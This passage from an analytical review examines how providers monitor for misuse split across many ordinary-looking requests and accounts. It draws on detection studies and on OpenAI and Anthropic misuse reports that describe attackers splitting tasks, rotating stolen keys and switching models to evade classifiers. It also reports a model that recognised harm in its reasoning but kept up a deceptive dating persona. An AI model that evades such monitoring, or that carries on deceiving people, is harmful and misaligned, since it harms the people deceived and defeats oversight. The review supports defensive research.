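Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined what can still be detected if these links fail. Khilar inserted groups of 50 simulated distillation accounts into real chatbot traffic and looked for accounts whose topics shifted together. The monitors caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

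Honest groups also limit detection, because students with the same homework or engineers running the same evaluation can look coordinated. Khilar proves that if an honest group identical to the attackers appears in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with false-alarm rate α can detect the attack at most α/π of the time. If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of attacks.

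Partial links can still help a great deal. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of all the accounts in the campaign. That test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could choose the best threshold afterwards, so a real provider would probably recover fewer.

The second assumption is that the provider cannot control how people use its answers. This is realistic when the user can copy the text or code the model returns, but less so when the provider's own agent runs the code, because the attacker may have to combine the parts where the provider can watch. A provider could also restrict the agent's tools or keep its work in a sandbox.

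The fixed catalogue of tasks helps some defences, which are given every harmful task and its parts in advance and, like Magnet, would be less effective against a new one. It also helps attackers, because it includes only tasks whose parts the service would answer and for which the researchers could create plenty of honest requests. A task that needs something rare or plainly dangerous would be easier to stop. All the tasks are computer programs, so the percentages may not apply to biology or fraud.

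### Identity checks, account costs and permissions

The provider can get around the limits by obtaining information that isn't in the requests or by making new accounts harder to get. New accounts can currently be cheap. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes open-source tools that pool accounts and their free allowances. It recommends that providers check eligibility when the model receives a request, limit the reuse of login credentials and watch for coordinated use of free allowances.

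Charging for accounts would deter large campaigns much more than small attacks. In one test by Sun's team, an attacker used an average of 3.45 accounts per task when there was no defence. A $10 charge per account would add about $35 to the cost of such an attack and $240,000 to the cost of a campaign with 24,000 accounts. The charge could also keep out honest users who have little money.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares them to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers such checks feasible for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, partly because the checks would apply to few customers. It warns that well-resourced criminals may hide their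 identities. A company whose chatbot has millions of users would have to check far more people, usually with less information about each.

Checking customers of computing services can also be less intrusive than monitoring for distributed attacks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that providers verify customers without reading their code or data. A monitor for distributed attacks has to store both the user's identity and the content of their requests for long enough to connect the fragments. A leak could therefore expose years of a named person's questions about health, work or politics.

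Privacy protections can also limit the data available to a monitor. *Clio* (2024), a system that groups Claude conversations while protecting individual users' privacy, helped Anthropic find coordinated accounts. But its analysis left out trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

A provider might be able to link one person's requests without knowing their name. Sun's team lists privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. For example, an outside organisation could certify that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. One person's requests would then stay in one history, which a per-user monitor could analyse as a whole. This wouldn't stop several people from dividing up a task, or one person from borrowing other people's accounts.

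Scoped authorisation, which limits particular capabilities to approved users, is a narrower option. DeepMind's report suggests vetting users who want capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. Like blocking a necessary fragment, this can stop a whole attack, and users who don't need the capability can remain anonymous. It burdens people who need the restricted capability, especially students and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Vetting everyone who needs the ordinary programming functions in the 91 tasks would be excessive.

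## What do recorded misuse cases and deployed safeguards show?

Nearly all the attacks in the experiments so far were synthetic. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they find on their services, including several cases in which people split harmful work into ordinary-looking requests. Where the companies explain how they caught these users, the evidence mostly came from the activity of an account or group of accounts over time. But some users revealed the scheme in a single message, for example by having the model write a briefing on it for their boss. The companies can report only the cases they catch, so these reports can't show how often monitoring fails.

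### An espionage campaign posing as security testing

GTG-1002, the espionage operation that *FragBench* reconstructed, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive testing.

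Real security testers make many of the same requests, so a classifier given only one task would have had little to distinguish them from the attackers. But Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which fits the cover story poorly because a company testing its own defences would hardly need it. A monitor that judges an agent's actions in context might have flagged that step, but the attackers already had the data by then.

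Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. This suggests that activity over time, rather than any one prompt, exposed the attack. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. It doesn't say how many accounts the operation used, which detector flagged it or when it began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before detection.

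### Job applications under false identities

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts used to help people apply for remote IT jobs, probably under false identities. The accounts' activity resembled known North Korean schemes. Many of the requests were for tailored résumés, application answers and help with interview questions, which honest job seekers also ask for.

Brown and colleagues cite this case as a reason for building BSD, arguing that the provider "needed to reason over many different user sequences" to stop it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the accounts, so this is an inference, but it is plausible because OpenAI identified two kinds of user whose requests fit together. One group wrote material for recruiting contractors, and the other, apparently the contractors, drafted messages asking about payment and the false identities.

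But some requests were suspicious by themselves. Users asked how to hide the location of company laptops and how to get around their security software. A single-turn classifier could have flagged those requests, and investigators could have found the rest from there. *FragBench*'s synthetic version of such a fraud also mixes requests that are suspicious by themselves with ones that aren't. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were or how long they were active, and it couldn't tell whether any of the applications succeeded.

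### Comments that look like ordinary opinions

In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes requests for cartoons and short comments, many claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold this opinion, so a comment expressing it is not evidence of misuse. The harm came from repeating the claim and hiding who was responsible.

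Investigators could learn much more from the accounts than from the comments. Users wrote their instructions in Chinese while asking for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. One uploaded a report on how to build social media accounts that would escape detection. In the other cluster, a user described the accounts they controlled as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

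OpenAI also matched the generated text and images to posts by apparently fake accounts on X. A monitor reading only ChatGPT traffic could not have found this link, even if it compared every account. Some accounts in the wider network didn't seem to use OpenAI's models for their posts. OpenAI doesn't say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned or how long it took to find them. The posts attracted little attention.

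### Splitting work across sessions in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse. The table describes four in which single requests or exchanges revealed little.

| Operation | What single requests looked like | How Anthropic says it found the operation |
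|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran | Ordinary web development | Doesn't say |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Engineering tasks with the purpose hidden | An internal investigation into suspected weapons work |
| Buying restricted goods for Russian customers | Price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches | Doesn't say |
| Dating apps with undisclosed AI characters | Role-play with a companion | Doesn't say |

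The Iranian case offers the most direct comparison between whole and split requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards worked "less consistently" when the user broke the work into smaller sessions, but gives no refusal rate for those sessions. The user worked through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations, so a monitor limited to one account's history could have missed part of the operation.

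Anthropic's safeguards also blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but enough got through for the group to develop guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. So even a correct flag may come after an attacker has obtained tools that a ban can't disable.

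In the Russian case, each request to a supplier was mundane, but the user also had Claude write briefings describing the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A single-turn classifier could in principle have flagged the briefings. Benchmarks that test only the fragments leave out this kind of evidence, which exists because people use the same model for their paperwork. A more careful attacker would do the paperwork on a private model, as in BSD's threat model.

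The dating apps show how little even a complete transcript can reveal. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people whom the apps had told they were meeting humans. Anthropic states that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. This seems slightly too strong, because the operator instructed the model never to disclose that it was automated. Ordinary role-play services might give a similar instruction, though, and the false advertising was outside the conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. A monitor that reads the reasoning might have caught those exchanges.

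### Was the Las Vegas bombing distributed misuse?

Brown and colleagues also cite the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. The driver, an American soldier, shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. He had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion, but it is much less clear whether his requests were a distributed attack.

Brown and colleagues quote an Associated Press description of the man's ChatGPT requests, which also appears in Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). According to the description, he wanted information on "explosive targets", the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. "Explosive targets" probably refers to rifle targets that explode when shot, rather than places to attack. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst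 in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he asked how much of one such product he could legally buy.

According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, the man behind the explosion sent at least 17 prompts in one hour, in plain English and without any known jailbreak technique. He seems to have used ChatGPT much as people use a search engine, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he split the task to avoid detection.

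A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter later asked ChatGPT the same 22 questions he had asked. It answered 21 in depth and refused one, about ammunition that would be sure to set off the explosive. This doesn't show that ChatGPT refused that question when he asked it. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity.

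Experts disagreed about the answers. Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, thought they contained nothing the driver couldn't have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought a model should refuse to list guns that could ignite the material. If she is right, a single-turn classifier should have caught at least one request, and the problem was more a gap in the rules than a lack of context.

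A monitor reading the whole hour of questions would have had more evidence, because together they covered explosives, how to detonate them, and guns. But a target shooter preparing for a weekend could ask many of the same questions. The strongest additional clue may have been his truck rental the next day, which OpenAI would not normally know about.

The local sheriff doubted that the searches could have raised flags before the explosion. According to Tom's Hardware, he was talking about government tracking, so his doubt is little evidence of what OpenAI could have detected. The case is also a poor example of the uplift that BSD measures, since Brown and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for including tasks that an internet search can solve.

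### Real-time classifiers as a first alarm

Anthropic's biology cases show how a single request blocked by a single-turn classifier can lead to a wider investigation. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus, along with every exchange connected with that request. Anthropic investigated further because of the content and the military institute involved. Its staff found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

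Classifiers can also limit which models people use for sensitive work. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical, but outsiders can't verify this without the transcripts.

Anthropic's classifier let two toxin research projects proceed largely unimpeded, by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow all the beneficial work in such fields while blocking all the harmful work, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. Matched benign requests pose the same problem.

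Anthropic's account of these cases includes no recall or false-positive rate for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their system to a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations, but the rate among working biologists could be far higher. Recall on real attacks is even harder to measure, because a company would have to know about the attacks it missed.

### When an account is not a person

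Companies also review accounts. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It later updated its classifiers and its probes, which are detectors that use a model's internal activations. We can't tell from the number of bans what share of misuse the review catches, or how many honest users it bans.

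An account's history can also mislead a monitor, because several people may use one account. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller that passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated the account as one person would combine these customers' questions, and it could miss one customer's attack among the other requests.

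Stolen credentials mix malicious and legitimate traffic in a different way. In spring 2026, a hacker attacked European political organisations using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. For a month, the hacker's software rotated among the keys so that the attack blended in with the owners' legitimate traffic. Blocking a stolen key stops the attacker from using it but also interrupts the customer's service.

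Correctly linked accounts may still be used mostly for harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group developing military drones in Russia, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A monitor would have to link the accounts without treating all their activity as weapons development.

### Searching stored traffic

Some misuse is easier to find after the fact, when there is time to compare many conversations. Anthropic's Clio (2024) was an early system for doing this. A language model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group without including private details. Analysts can then look for unusual patterns without reading every transcript. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that generated spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

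This approach works best when misuse is repetitive enough to form a group. The seven fragments of a single attack might fall into seven different groups, each full of legitimate requests on the same subject as the fragment. Privacy rules that hide very small groups would make such an attack even harder to detect.

Anthropic has since described a more targeted search, which covered 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search started with users Anthropic considered higher-risk. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 were worrying, how many it missed or whether the search used Clio or a successor. The search didn't prevent anything during those 30 days, but it could help Anthropic act sooner against the same users later.

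### How much history can a provider keep?

A monitor can search only the history the provider has kept. Suppose an attacker sends seven fragments two weeks apart, and the provider deletes conversations after 30 days. The attack takes 84 days, but the provider never holds more than three fragments at once. A monitor that needs four to recognise the attack will miss it, even if all seven came from one account.

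Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their content. The platform for life scientists used this kind of contract to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same kind of contract. A single-turn classifier can still check these requests as they arrive, but a monitor that compares sessions can't work because the provider hasn't stored the earlier ones.

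One compromise is to delete the conversations and keep a smaller record, such as BSD's buffer or Magnet's inventory. Less text would leak if someone stole it. But a file stating that a named person has three of the four components of a weapon is still highly sensitive, especially if that person is innocent.

The published investigations show how much personal information longer retention would preserve. In one hacking case, Anthropic learned what two students were studying, where one had done an internship and which company had interviewed them for a job. These details help identify attackers, but a provider that keeps all its users' conversations will hold similar details about honest people.

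Some of the data comes from people who never chose to use the provider's service. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot passed Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. The requests included working passwords and confidential code. If Anthropic kept all its traffic for misuse monitoring, it would keep them too.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it doesn't claim they intended harm and identifying them could hurt them. As a result, outsiders can't judge whether the suspicions were fair. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported country, which is much easier to establish than a harmful purpose.

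### Restricted access in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, restricts many biology requests that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and it has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than earlier models. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public.

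Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but while the safeguards may have worked, it may also be that fewer people had access or that Anthropic missed some misuse. Publishing the number of users and the amount of monitored traffic for each model would help separate these explanations.

For general access, Anthropic can require identity checks when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Determined users can sometimes evade these measures. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of the bans and was using new identities within weeks.

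Vetting for a trusted programme also has to cover more than identity. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, so a check of their profession alone would have admitted them. The provider would need to assess their institution and research, which could exclude honest scientists at institutions it distrusts or knows little about. Anthropic says account and institutional signals will be necessary, but gives no admission criteria or error rates in its discussion of the biology cases.

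Attackers also target restricted models. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, according to Anthropic. The group had already stolen working keys to several companies' models from an AI vendor, so a provider with good security can still be exposed through its partners.

Users who run into strong safeguards may switch to other models. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The life-science platform automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people using different models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part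 of the operation unless the companies share what they find, as both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do.

Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would move to models on their own computers within a year, which would end this kind of visibility. Not all attackers have moved, since Anthropic was still finding state-linked groups and criminals on its service in August 2026. But some had started to combine Claude with models they ran themselves. A Chinese researcher building military targeting software ran a private model alongside Claude, and a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that runs entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the surveillance system still works.
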